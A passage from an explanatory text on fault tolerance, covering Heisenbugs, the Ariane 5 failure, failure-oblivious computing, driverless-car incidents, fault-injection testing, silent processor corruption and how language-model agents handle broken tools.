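The low share for hardware is more reliable, because Gray could compare it with the number of parts that must have broken. He estimated that the sample included about 50,000 hardware faults, of which fewer than one in a thousand interrupted service. Fail-fast modules with spares had worked for hardware, which left people and software as the main causes. In *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990*, Gray (1990) found that software had risen to 62% of reported outages, followed by system operations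 at 15%. We cannot tell from these shares whether software had become worse, because a cause's share also rises when other causes become rarer.

### Bugs that disappear on a second try

A process pair helps against software bugs even though both processors run the same program. Gray's explanation was that most bugs left in well-tested software depend on rare circumstances, such as two events happening in an unusual order or a device failing for a moment. When the backup repeats the operation, the circumstances have changed and the operation usually succeeds. Gray called these bugs Heisenbugs because they tend to disappear when someone looks for them. A Bohrbug causes a failure every time, so testers usually find it before release.

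Gray offered this as a conjecture and tested it once, on the spooler error logs of several dozen Tandem systems. The spooler, which queues documents for printing, consisted of fail-fast processes. When one process detected a fault, it stopped and another retried the operation. If the second also failed, Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug. Only one of 132 software faults was a Bohrbug.

This is good evidence that a retry usually got past the faults this program detected, but much weaker evidence about software in general. The spooler was a single program that its maker had tested and used for some time. The log counts faults rather than distinct bugs, so one timing bug that caused a hundred faults would account for most of the total. It also includes only faults that a check caught, so it would not show a process printing the wrong page undetected or a retry producing a wrong result. Gray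 also cites a less favourable figure from IBM's MVS operating system, whose recovery routines managed to keep the system running 76% of the time.

### Bugs that come back

This kind of recovery fails when a bug depends only on the input. Suppose the payment service crashes whenever it reads a refund. The primary crashes on Monday's first refund, and the backup takes over, reads the same record and crashes too. One bad record can take down every replica this way, and restarting them doesn't help. The system needs a limit on retries, after which it sets the record aside and alerts a person. The payment service also has to withhold its total, because a total without that record would be wrong.

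Such bugs were common in ordinary software. Of 139 serious bugs that users reported around 1999 in three open-source programs (the Apache web server, the GNOME desktop and the MySQL database), 113 (81%) caused a failure every time on the same input. One version of Apache crashed when a browser requested a very long web address. MySQL crashed when a query that asked for sorted results found no records. Another 14 bugs depended on a condition that would probably persist through a restart, such as a full disk. A generic restart or process pair would probably have survived only the remaining 12 (9%). Five of these depended on exact timing, and most of the others on a temporary condition such as a slow network.

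The 9% here and the 131 out of 132 in the spooler log differ partly because of how the failures were counted. The 139 are distinct bugs and the 132 are occurrences, and people may not report a failure that they can't reproduce. Tandem also probably tested its software more thoroughly than the open-source projects did. But its design helped too. In later field data from its operating system, process pairs recovered from 82% of software faults. In many of these cases the backup started from a different state than the primary or didn't repeat the task that had failed, and in others the bug had affected only the backup. Without such cases, the share of true timing-dependent bugs was about 29%.

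A backup that differs from the primary can survive more bugs, because an exact copy can preserve the damage. Suppose a timing bug corrupts the payment service's subtotal at 7:50, the service saves its state at 7:51, and it crashes at 7:52. The backup starts from the saved state, including the corrupted subtotal, and crashes too, even though the bug was a Heisenbug. In experiments that inserted bugs into a text editor and the database Postgres, the program had saved its state between the bug taking effect and the crash in about 35% of crashes. If only 15% of bugs are Heisenbugs, and 35% of those crashes leave a corrupted saved state, a generic restart can survive at most 65% of 15%, or about 10% of crashes. This estimate is rough because it combines bug counts from one group of programs with crash data from another.

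Saving less often would reduce the risk, but a service has to save its state before it sends anything it can't take back, or it may contradict itself after a crash. It can still run its checks immediately before each save, and save only what it can't recompute. The payment service would save the card company's file and the record of which totals it has sent, and add up the payments again after every restart.

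## When stopping does more harm than continuing

The shop's owner can wait a day for a total, so stopping the payment service does little harm. A rocket in flight needs its guidance continuously. Critics of halting usually cite the first flight of the European launcher Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. The rocket lost its guidance 37 seconds after ignition, and the flight ended, because two computers stopped as their specification required.

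### The first flight of Ariane 5

The rocket steered using an inertial reference system, a unit whose computer calculates velocity and attitude (which way the rocket points) from gyroscopes and accelerometers. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the main computer would switch to the other if the active one failed.

Before lift-off, each unit also runs an alignment calculation to find its starting orientation. On the earlier Ariane 4, this calculation went on for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that a late hold in the countdown would not force the crew to repeat an alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it because they were reluctant to change software that worked. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces what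 followed:

1. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value in the alignment calculation that depends on this velocity grew too large for a 16-bit integer, which can hold at most 32,767, and the conversion raised an exception.
2. The specification gave one response to any exception: report the failure, save the details and shut the processor down. The backup unit did this first, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
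3. In shutting down, the active unit sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data.
4. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, broke up and destroyed itself.

The programmers had looked for this kind of overflow and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the processor's workload under 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right for Ariane 4, but nobody checked the values against Ariane 5's trajectory.

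The Inquiry Board attributed the loss of the flight to the decision to shut down the processor after the overflow, not to the overflow alone. A unit can't restart in flight because the attitude is too hard to recalculate. The Board blamed the decision on a culture that considered only random hardware failures, for which switching to a backup makes sense. The backup was useless here because both units had the same bug.

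The Board recommended confining exceptions, where feasible, to the task that raises them. On Ariane 5 this would have ended a calculation that no longer served any purpose, and the attitude data would have stayed correct. The Board also recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending "best effort data", which is riskier. If the overflow had been in the attitude calculation itself, that data might have been badly wrong, and the main computer would have steered by it. The risk is still reasonable for the last working unit, since a rocket without attitude data is lost anyway, but a unit with a healthy partner should stop and let the partner take over.

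The active unit was not fail-silent either, because it put something other than flight data on the bus. Staying silent would not have saved the rocket, but the mix-up resembles the incident in which Wu's assistant mistook a web server's error page for news.

### Failure-oblivious computing

A more radical proposal is to let ordinary programs continue despite their errors. *Enhancing Server Availability and Security Through Failure-Oblivious Computing* (Rinard, Cadar and colleagues, 2004) applied this to memory errors in C programs. Such a program may reserve space for 100 characters and then write 120, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. Attackers exploit these errors to take control of servers. A safer compiler can add a check to every memory access and end the program when a check fails. Rinard and colleagues kept the checks, but their compiled programs discard invalid writes, make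 up values for invalid reads, and continue.

One program searched past the end of a block of memory for a "/" character and would have searched forever if the made-up values never included one. The compiler therefore cycles through all the small integers, supplying 0 and 1 more often than the rest because programs read those values most.

Rinard and colleagues tested five widely used programs with known memory errors: the Apache web server, the Sendmail mail server, the mail readers Pine and Mutt, and the file manager Midnight Commander. They compared each with a version that stopped at the first error.

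- Pine crashed at start-up if the mailbox contained a message with an unusual sender field. Restarting didn't help, because the message was still there, and the user had to remove it with another program. The failure-oblivious version cut the field short in the message list, where only its beginning was visible anyway.
- Sendmail made a memory error every time it woke up to look for work, so the stopping version could not run at all. The failure-oblivious version also survived an attack message. It discarded the excess characters, and Sendmail's ordinary check then rejected the address as too long.
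- Apache replaces a crashed process with a new one, so both versions survived. Under repeated attack, though, the failure-oblivious version served about 5.7 times as many requests, because it spent no time on restarts.

The checks slowed Apache by 3% to 6% and made some Pine operations up to eight times slower, though those operations still took only about three milliseconds.

The method worked because these servers handle one request and then move on to the next, so a wrong value in one request seldom affects another. Rinard and colleagues expected it to suit numerical programs less well, since one error can affect most of the results. The payment service is that kind of program. If it lost the third record and read a made-up 0 instead, it would send $200 with no sign of an error.

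The evidence on the five servers also covers crashes better than wrong results. Rinard and colleagues ran the failure-oblivious Apache on their project's website for nine months, saw nothing unusual and received no complaints. This test would have revealed a crash or a garbled page, but a slightly wrong answer could easily have gone unnoticed. They acknowledged that their method hides errors and offered an optional log of those errors. They also worried about a "bystander effect", in which programmers take less care because they expect something else to catch their mistakes.

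*Treating Bugs As Allergies* (Qin, Tucek and Zhou, 2005) called the approach unsafe for applications such as online banking because it guesses what the programmer intended. A wrong guess may introduce a silent error that surfaces much later, and the altered run is then hard to diagnose. The paper's alternative, Rx, returns the program to a recent checkpoint and runs the same code again under changed conditions, for example with extra space around each block of memory. These changes stay within what the programmer was entitled to expect, so they don't invent data. As a last resort, Rx drops the request that triggered the failure.

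In *Exhaustive Exploration of the Failure-oblivious Computing Search Space*, Durieux, Hamadi and colleagues (2017) tested how often a program can guess its way past a crash and still give an acceptable result. They took 16 real crashes in Java programs, all caused by using an object that didn't exist, and tried every combination of workarounds their tool allowed, such as skipping the line or substituting a new object. Only 8,460 of the 53,298 combinations (15.9%) passed the checks in the test that reproduced the crash. One bug accounts for 51,785 of the combinations tried, and without it the share that passed is about half. The share ranged from none to all depending on the bug, and in one case the tool found 14 ways to continue and the test rejected every result.

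These percentages depend on how well the tests catch wrong results. Research on failure-oblivious computing usually counts a run as successful if it doesn't crash. Durieux and colleagues also used the tests' assertions about the result, which 14 of the 16 tests had. They found that some assertions were weaker than others, and weaker assertions let more wrong results count as successes.

### Keeping aircraft under control

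When a system can't be allowed to stop, engineers have mostly relied on redundant copies rather than guessing. *Architectural Principles for Safety-Critical Real-Time Applications* (Lala and Harper, 1994) describes this practice in aircraft and spacecraft. Some fighter aircraft are unstable by design and can go out of control if they don't receive correct inputs every 40 to 100 milliseconds. Their flight computers have to be fail-operational, meaning that enough working copies remain after a fault to keep producing correct commands.

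A system can keep running even if its parts stop when they fail. The DC-10 airliner's automatic landing system had two identical channels, each with a pair of computers that disconnected on a fault, leaving the other channel in control. Ariane 5 had much the same arrangement, but it failed because one bug disabled both channels. The Space Shuttle guarded against this with a fifth computer, running independently written software, that the crew could switch to if the four main ones failed together.

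The requirement can change with the number of faults. The Shuttle's computers had to be able to complete the mission after any one failure and return safely to a runway after any two. It can also change from one moment to the next. In an automatic landing in the worst visibility, only about 15 seconds are critical. At a height of 100 feet, the pilot checks whether the system could keep working after a fault, and climbs away if it couldn't. The check comes at that height because abandoning the automatic landing before then uses only some fuel and time, while giving up a few seconds later could destroy the aircraft.

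By contrast, a jet engine shuts down in flight if one of the two computers that control it fails, because the aircraft has other engines. Airlines accept about one such shutdown per million flight hours for each engine.

### Two driverless-car cases

A driverless car falls between the engine and the fighter. It can stop almost anywhere, but some places are dangerous to stop in.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked but ran over her and stopped with her underneath. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car started moving again about a twentieth of a second later and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

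The car moved because Cruise had designed it to pull over out of traffic after some collisions and stay put after others, depending on factors such as the point of impact. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) confirms that the car pulled over because its software misclassified this collision as a side impact. Carrier Management (2024) reported that an engineering analysis commissioned by General Motors found that the car also had the wrong location for both the woman and itself. The industry calls the state a car is meant to reach in such situations a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman points out that the term only requires a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option.

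Koopman argues that the car had enough information to wait, because its sensors had tracked a pedestrian who was hit a few feet away and then vanished. He says a person should at least have had to approve any further movement. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. The dragging ended because the trapped pedestrian made a wheel slip, and the software responded by slowing the car to a halt. Otherwise the dragging might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

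Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025, noting that Cruise had ceased operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025). Cruise also admitted giving NHTSA a false report about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

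In the second case, driverless cars stopped too readily. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's cars stopped in front of dark signals and others in the middle of intersections, where drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. So many asked at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service and had its cars pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves. It has since been giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they can act "more decisively".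 This is the company's own account, but news reports agree that stationary cars made the traffic worse.

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, and many of the Waymo cars should have kept moving. Neither a fixed rule to stop when in doubt nor a fixed rule to clear the road would have been right in both cases.

### A rule for stopping or continuing

Let *p* be the probability that the component's state is wrong in a way that affects its next action. If it continues, it loses nothing when the state is right and pays the cost of a wrong action when the state is wrong, so its expected loss is *p* times that cost. If it stops, it pays the cost of stopping either way. It should therefore continue only while

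*p* × cost of a wrong action < cost of stopping

or, dividing both sides, while *p* is below the cost of stopping divided by the cost of a wrong action. If a wrong transfer costs the shop's owner 100 and a missing one costs 2, the threshold is 2/100, or 2%. The units don't matter, because only the ratio counts.

| Situation | Cost of a wrong action | Cost of stopping | Continue while *p* is below |
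|---|---|---|---|
| A second machine can finish the total by eight | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| The owner can wait until tomorrow | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| The owner has to pay suppliers tonight | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Ariane 5's active unit after the backup had stopped | 100 | 100 | 100% |

In the last row, stopping and steering wrongly both lose the rocket, so any chance of being right is worth taking.

The three inputs are not easy to estimate. *p* depends on how often errors occur and how often the check raises a false alarm. Suppose the payment service has a bad total on one evening in 1,000, and a plausibility check catches 99% of bad totals but also rejects 1% of good ones. Only about 9% of the totals it rejects are bad, which is still enough to justify stopping. If bad totals occur on one evening in 10,000, only about 1% of rejected totals are bad, and under the rule the service should send the total.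 This problem rarely arises with a checksum, because a mismatch almost always means that something has changed.

An exception can also prove an error that doesn't matter. On Ariane 5, the alignment value was definitely wrong, but the attitude was almost certainly right. The specification treated an error in either the same way.

Worse, the component estimating *p* may itself be faulty. The Cruise car had classified the collision and acted on its classification, so using the same software to estimate its own chance of error would not have helped much. Independent evidence, such as the wheel slip, is more useful.

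An engineer who is unsure of *p* should use its average rather than its most likely value. Suppose *p* is probably 0.5%, but there is a 10% chance that an unknown bug makes it 50%. The average is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5.5%, so the service should stop, even though it should continue if *p* were known to be 0.5%.

The harm from a wrong action is hard to estimate because the worst cases are rare. Cruise spent about three weeks using driving records and simulations to estimate how often a collision like this one, with a risk of serious injury, might recur. Its estimate spanned a tenfold range, from once every 10 million miles to once every 100 million. Losses from an undetected error also add up. If the payment service keeps running with a bad memory cell, the owner may be short every evening until someone notices, so counting only one wrong transfer underestimates the loss.

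The harm from stopping depends on what else has stopped. One stationary car is a nuisance, but Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed out that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency crews after an earthquake or fire. If designers estimate this harm from single breakdowns, they will set the threshold for stopping too low for an event that stops the whole fleet.

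### Degraded modes and handing over to a person

So far the rule has only two options, stopping and continuing, but a designer can often add others. In a degraded mode, the component does less, so that a mistake does less harm. For example, the payment service could transfer a small advance and hold back the rest until morning. It could also hand the decision to the clerk by asking for a check of the total before eight.

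Suppose the advance causes 0.5 of inconvenience and limits the damage from a wrong total to a further 10. Asking the clerk costs 1, and the clerk overlooks one bad total in 50, which adds an average of 2 when the total is wrong. With these invented costs, each option is the cheapest over some range:

| Option | Cost if the state is right | Average cost if it is wrong | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
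| Send the whole total | 0 | 100 | below 0.6% |
| Pay an advance | 0.5 | 10.5 | 0.6% to 6% |
| Ask the clerk | 1 | 3 | 6% to 50% |
| Stop | 2 | 2 | above 50% |

The service now has two thresholds in place of the single one of 2%. It stops sending full totals at 0.6%, but stops entirely only when the total is more likely to be wrong than right.

These ranges hold only if the clerk is available. If the clerk is so busy that asking costs 2, asking is never better than stopping, and the advance becomes the best choice up to 15%. Waymo's cars had this problem on the evening of the power cut. For example, if 1,000 cars each ask for help once in five hours, they send 200 requests an hour, and five people who need 30 seconds per answer can handle 600. If a power cut makes every car ask once in 20 minutes, there are 3,000 requests an hour, five times what the staff can answer. The staff numbers looked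 generous because the designers assumed that cars would need help independently of each other, the same assumption that fails for replicas with a shared bug.

A handover also takes time, and the component has to do something while it waits. A car that waits for an answer in the middle of an intersection is stopped in one of the worst possible places. It should ask before it enters, as the pilot checks the landing system at 100 feet, and it needs a default action in case no answer comes. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios, so a car could not count on reaching anyone. AI agents that hand work back to people face the same limits, since an agent that asks too often can exhaust its users' attention before an important question comes up.

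## Testing whether a component really fails in the promised way

The payment service's specification allows a wrong total on at most one evening in 100,000, and its design may rely on a coverage of 99.9%. Confirming either figure by waiting for real failures would take too long. In the earlier example a machine fails on one evening in 1,000, so one machine would need about 8,200 years to produce 3,000 failures, and a thousand machines would still need more than eight years. Engineers therefore cause faults on purpose and record what the component does, a method called fault injection.

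### How a fault-injection test works

A test of the payment service could go like this:

1. Run the service on a payment file without any fault, and keep the total and everything the service writes to disk. Engineers call this the golden run.
2. Run it again on the same file, and flip one randomly chosen bit at a random moment.
3. Compare everything that left the service with the golden run.
4. Repeat this thousands of times with other bits, moments and files.

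Suppose 10,000 runs end as follows:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| The right total, on time | 6,000 |
| No total | 3,990 |
| A wrong total | 10 |

The ten wrong totals are escapes. Coverage is a share of failures, and the service failed in only 4,000 of the 10,000 runs, so the escape rate is 10 in 4,000 and the coverage is 99.75%. Dividing by all the runs would raise the coverage to 99.9% and let a maker improve the score by adding memory that the service never uses, since flips there do no harm.

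The comparison has to include everything that remains after the run, such as saved data. A service might send the right total but save a wrong subtotal that makes the next day's total wrong. The comparison also has to run long enough to catch delayed effects. One early experiment watched each fault for two minutes, so it would have missed any effect that appeared later.

Engineers can inject faults in hardware, software or simulation. In hardware, they have exposed chips to radiation from californium-252, forced wrong voltages onto the pins, and used electromagnetic interference. These methods are expensive, and radioactive material is awkward to handle. Using software to overwrite memory or alter a program's instructions is cheaper and does much the same job. The results can mislead, though, because real hardware might have stopped the fault, or changed its form, before it reached a program.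 In a simulation, engineers can inject a fault into any part of a chip, but the simulation runs far more slowly than the chip itself.

The result applies only to the kinds of fault injected. If the payment service runs on error-correcting memory and the test flips single bits in that memory, the hardware will repair every flip and the service will pass. A buyer would learn nothing from the test about power loss, a full disk or a bug in the adding program. A good test therefore uses a mix of faults based on records of real failures, and the maker should publish the mix with the score.

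### Early measurements on computers and databases

Many designs assume that an ordinary computer, with no second copy to compare against, is fail-silent. Rela, Madeira and Silva (1996) tested this assumption in *Experimental evaluation of the fail-silent behaviour in programs with consistency checks*. Earlier experiments had shown that with only simple built-in checks, such as memory protection, which stops a program from touching memory it doesn't own, more than 10% of faults could lead to wrong output. Rela and colleagues added checks to the programs themselves, which stopped about 40% of the wrong outputs that the built-in checks missed. If the rate starts at 10%, about 6% of faults would still lead to wrong output, which is far too high for any design that depends on fail-silence.

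A 1998 experiment ran a similar test for software bugs, using the database Postgres. The database ran on a simulated computer, so every run could be repeated exactly. The experiment covered 13 types of fault, with 50 runs each. Two types flipped bits in memory, and the others imitated programming mistakes, such as a deleted instruction or a comparison that is off by one. After each run, the experimenters compared the files on disk with the files at successive moments of a fault-free run. If the files matched those from any one moment, the database had in effect stopped cleanly at that point.

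In 46 of the 650 runs (7%), Postgres wrote bad data before it detected the error and halted. Undoing unfinished transactions after the halt reduced the number to 15 (2%). The median run executed 4.3 million instructions after the fault took effect, compared with 13.8 million for the median run that left bad data. The longer delay in runs that left bad data supports Gray's insistence on a short delay between fault and detection.

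The 7% is a share of all runs, including the 44% in which the database finished its work normally. Postgres or the operating system halted the program in about 357 runs. Bad data came before the halt in about 13% of those, or 4% with transactions, which means coverage of about 87% and 96%. The experimenters had already made Postgres stricter than usual by halting it after any warning. However, they usually injected five faults per run, while real failures seldom involve so many, and they tested only one program.

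Recovery methods also differ in how much bad state they preserve. Chandra and Chen (2002), in *The Impact of Recovery Mechanisms on the Likelihood of Saving Corrupted State*, distinguish methods built for one application from generic ones, such as checkpointing, that work independently of the program. A generic method cannot leave out the data most likely to be wrong.

### What a test with no escapes proves

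Suppose the payment service fails 3,000 times under injection and never sends a wrong total. Its escape rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is *e*, the chance of seeing no escape in *n* failures is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

We can ask how large *e* could be before a clean result becomes a surprise, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving gives

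*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean failures, the escape rate is therefore below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

| Claimed coverage | Failures needed, with no escape |
|---|---|
| 99% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 99.94%, where Powell's two crash-only units become the better choice | 5,000 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 |
| 99.99994%, the same point for three crash-only units | 5 million |

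In the invented test above, only 40% of the flips made the service fail, so 3,000 failures would take 7,500 injections.

A single escape raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the maker needs about 4,700 failures to support the same 99.9%. If the maker fixes the cause of the escape, the count has to start again with new faults, because repeating the old ones shows only that the fix works for them.

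The rule also shows that a small sample with no escapes proves little. In the Postgres experiment, none of the 50 runs with synchronisation faults (mistakes in how processes take turns) left bad data on disk. That result is compatible with an escape rate of up to 6%, which is close to the average for all the faults.

The formula assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the faults the component will encounter in use, so three thousand flips of the same bit would count as roughly one trial. No number of trials can make up for leaving out a kind of fault.

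### Processors that compute wrongly

Large data centres have found processor cores that sometimes give a wrong answer without reporting an error. "We are accustomed to thinking of computers as fail-stop," wrote Govindaraju (2021) in *Cores that don't count*, a paper from Google. These cores, which the paper calls "mercurial", had passed the manufacturer's tests, and a small change to a program could greatly change how often they gave wrong answers.

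Google reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. Meta reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines. One Meta machine occasionally calculated the size of a file as zero, and a database lost files as a result.

Neither company gave an exact rate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave one for Alibaba Cloud in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*. They tested more than a million processors over 32 months, using 633 test programs supplied by the chip manufacturer, and found that 3.61 in 10,000 computed wrongly. The manufacturer confirmed every faulty processor. Tests before a machine entered service found 3.26 per 10,000, and regular tests afterwards found the other 0.35. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across nine chip designs, and newer designs were no better.

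The earlier coverage estimate of 0.9975 for ordinary servers used a rate of 0.01% for silently faulty processors. Alibaba's full rate would lower it to about 0.991. Counting only the faulty processors that passed the tests before entering service would raise it to about 0.999. Both new estimates are rough, because they compare counts over several years with a yearly rate of ordinary failures.

Wang and colleagues also explain why the usual checks do poorly here. As with the faulty addition earlier, a checksum computed after the error matches the wrong value. The checksum calculation can also go wrong, because it often uses vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and are among the features most prone to these defects. In one case, a storage application kept reporting corrupted data, and after weeks of work engineers traced the reports to a processor whose checksum instruction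 sometimes gave wrong results.

Range checks fail for another reason, which is that many errors barely change the value. In double-precision numbers (the usual format for scientific calculation), 99.9% of errors changed the result by less than 0.02%. Errors in whole numbers were often larger, and 40% of those in 32-bit integers changed the value by more than 100%. The payment service counts whole cents, so a plausibility check would catch more errors there than in a weather simulation.

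### What the fleet tests miss

A fleet test has no golden run of the customers' own work, so it runs programs whose answers the engineers already know, which may not trigger the defect. At Alibaba, one round of the 633 programs took 10.55 hours, or one minute each. A faulty processor made hundreds of errors a minute under some programs but only one in 100 minutes under others. A one-minute run has only a 1% chance of catching an error that rare. By the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule, a 95% chance takes about 300 minutes.

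Temperature also affects whether a test finds a fault. One processor failed a certain test only above 59 °C, well within its permitted range, and days of testing at lower temperatures found nothing. After an update to the test software, some errors became rarer, although the tests themselves had not changed, because the new version ran more efficiently and heated the chips less. Wang and colleagues built an improved procedure that heats the processors first and gives more time to tests that have found faults before. On six faulty processors, it found more of the known errors and took about one hour instead of ten. This comparison covers only errors that some earlier test had found.

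Meta's two test systems allow a rough estimate of what remains undetected. Fleetscanner tests machines that are out of production, and Ripple runs alongside production work (Meta, 2022). *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) reports that Fleetscanner runs for minutes, covers the fleet about every 60 days and finds about 93% of the detected defects. Ripple's tests take milliseconds, cover the fleet about every 7 days and find about 77%.

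If the two systems together account for all the detected defects, their findings overlap on about 70% of them. Ripple therefore caught 70 of every 93 defects that Fleetscanner caught, or about three quarters. If Ripple also caught three quarters of all the defects that exist, the 77 it found per 100 detected would imply a total of about 102, and the two systems together would have missed only about 2%.

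That estimate is almost certainly too low, because the same cases are probably hard for both tests, as they are for Littlewood and Rushby's diverse programs. Semiconductor Engineering's *Detecting Defect-Induced Silent Data Corruptions in CPUs (Stanford, Google)* (2026) summarises a newer technique, ITHICA, that turns any program into a test by checking its instructions as they run. On more than 3,000 servers, its checks found 39% more defective machines than the checks already built into the same industrial test programs. Published rates of faulty processors are therefore better read as minimums.

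### Silent errors in training AI models

Training a large language model keeps thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, working on one calculation for weeks. At Meta, training runs on 16,000 GPUs had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. Silent corruption in a GPU accounted for about 1.4% of these failures, or roughly one every eight days. Google has seen silent corruption every week or two in the clusters of its own AI chips.

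These counts include only the cases that engineers traced to a chip. Meta (2025) warns that such errors can go unnoticed for long periods unless they cause a large deviation, and that tracing them to a particular device takes costly monitoring. In training, these errors may appear as an unexplained crash or a sudden jump in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. A software bug can cause either, so engineers may spend a long time looking for a bug when the chip is at fault.

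Passing standard tests doesn't prove that a component fails in the promised way. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, found that its synthetic test programs missed over 60% of defective devices. *SDCs in the Wild*, its study of 23 defective GPUs from a large training cluster, reports that many of the defects developed with age, so passing a test on delivery gives limited assurance about how a GPU will behave later. The errors also depended on the data and on which unit of the chip was working, and a GPU could pass a general stress test and still miscalculate during real training.

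All these figures come from training. A model answering users has no loss to monitor, and a wrong answer caused by a faulty chip would look like one of the model's own mistakes. An operator could repeat the request on another chip and compare the answers, but this works only if the model gives the same output each time on working hardware.

### Software that breaks its own promises

A program can also break a documented promise without a hardware fault. PostgreSQL's old handling of failed flushes could silently break its promise that completed transactions survive a crash. If the payment service lost its record of sent totals in a restart, it would break its promise never to send the same total twice, but both copies would pass every check on their content.

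Comparing a run with the golden run cannot reveal such a bug if both runs contain it. The refund bug, for example, would produce the same wrong total in both runs.

The tester therefore has to compare the output with the promise itself. For the payment service, the promises could become rules such as "at most one transfer per shop per day" and "the month's transfers equal the card company's monthly statement". A separate program can check these rules during the tests and every day in normal use. The tests should include restarts, full disks and late files, because promises about repetition and recovery matter only when something has interrupted the work.

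### Injected faults and real ones

Chatzopoulos and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence. They simulated the arithmetic units of five processor designs and permanently forced the output of a single logic gate to 0 or 1. They made 3,000 injections per unit, which gave about 225,000 simulated faulty chips, and ran 30 programs on each. (The paper reports 67.5 million runs, but 225,000 times 30 is 6.75 million.) The 3,000 injections were meant to estimate the chance of silent corruption to within about two percentage points, not to apply the 3/*n* rule.

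In the simulation, a faulty integer adder usually crashed the program, because programs use adders to work out memory addresses. In sorting and searching programs, a faulty multiplier silently corrupted the output about 100 times as often as a faulty adder did. Part of that difference arises because Chatzopoulos and colleagues assumed that every gate was equally likely to be defective, and multipliers have about 30 times as many gates as adders. The comparison required a simulation because fleet tests identify a bad chip without showing which gate is at fault. Chatzopoulos and colleagues used data from Meta's fleet for the number of bad chips, which a simulation can't measure.

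Some real defects also fell outside what the simulations covered. Of the 27 faulty processors that Wang and colleagues studied closely, 8 computed correctly but failed to keep data consistent when several cores shared it. Real errors often come and go with heat and workload, so Chatzopoulos and colleagues present the rate of silent errors from their permanent faults as an upper limit. Many fault-injection models assume that single bits flip at random positions, but Wang and colleagues found that errors were more common at certain positions and sometimes changed several bits at once. In a later article, *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, Wang and Zhang say that such mismatches help explain why many existing protections are inefficient.

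| | Injected faults | Faults in a fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Which faults occur | Those the testers thought of | Whatever goes wrong in use |
| Correct result | Known from the golden run | Known only for test programs or where a second source exists |
| Escapes counted | All that appear while the testers are watching | Only those that someone notices |
| What it estimates | The share of failures that escape | The number of faulty machines, as a minimum |

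The payment service needs both fault injection and field data. Injection can support a coverage of 99.9% before the first shop signs up. After that, the clerk can count real escapes by comparing totals with the card company's figures. At the promised rate, a shop has only about a 0.4% chance of getting a wrong total in its first year, so if one does, the promise is probably false. A year without a wrong total at one shop is weak evidence, because it only limits the chance of an error each evening to 3/365, or nearly 1%. The same result at 1,000 shops covers 365,000 evenings and lowers the limit to about one in 120,000. That is just enough to support the promise, as long as the shops don't share a machine or a bug that could affect them all on the same evening.

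## How language-model agents fail when something goes wrong

Armstrong's program for translating instructions into numeric codes stops at "jump" because none of its rules covers that instruction. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of permitted actions leading to a goal, likewise returns failure when no permitted action applies. An agent built on a language model always has something to output, because at every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and these probabilities always add up to 1. Whether the model continues with "The data are incomplete" or "The total is $244" depends on its training and on the text it has received so far.

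Ordinary programs can also produce wrong results silently if their rules are wrong. In the assistant system that Wu documented, one program identified the fields of a model's output by their line numbers. When the model occasionally left out a line, every later field moved up by one, and users received messages with a separator string as the title. In the same system, when a weekly review job's call to the model failed, an ordinary script collected leftover headings, sent them out as the review and recorded that a model had written it. The result looked plausible enough that the problem went unnoticed for weeks. In both cases a programmer had written a rule that handled the situation badly, but an agent can produce a wrong answer in a situation for which nobody wrote a rule.

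### Breaking an agent's tools on purpose

Kaynar and colleagues used fault injection to measure how often this happens. They gave four agents 30 tasks, each needing two to seven tool calls, on real files and databases and a local web server. In each faulted run, their software broke the first call that matched a chosen target, such as a query to a particular table. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared up on half of the retries. The other six faults were permanent: a refused permission, a missing login, a missing file, a script that ended in an error, garbled output, and partial data. Partial-data replies looked successful but had missing rows or altered numbers. Every task had a second route to the answer, so an agent could in principle recover from any fault.

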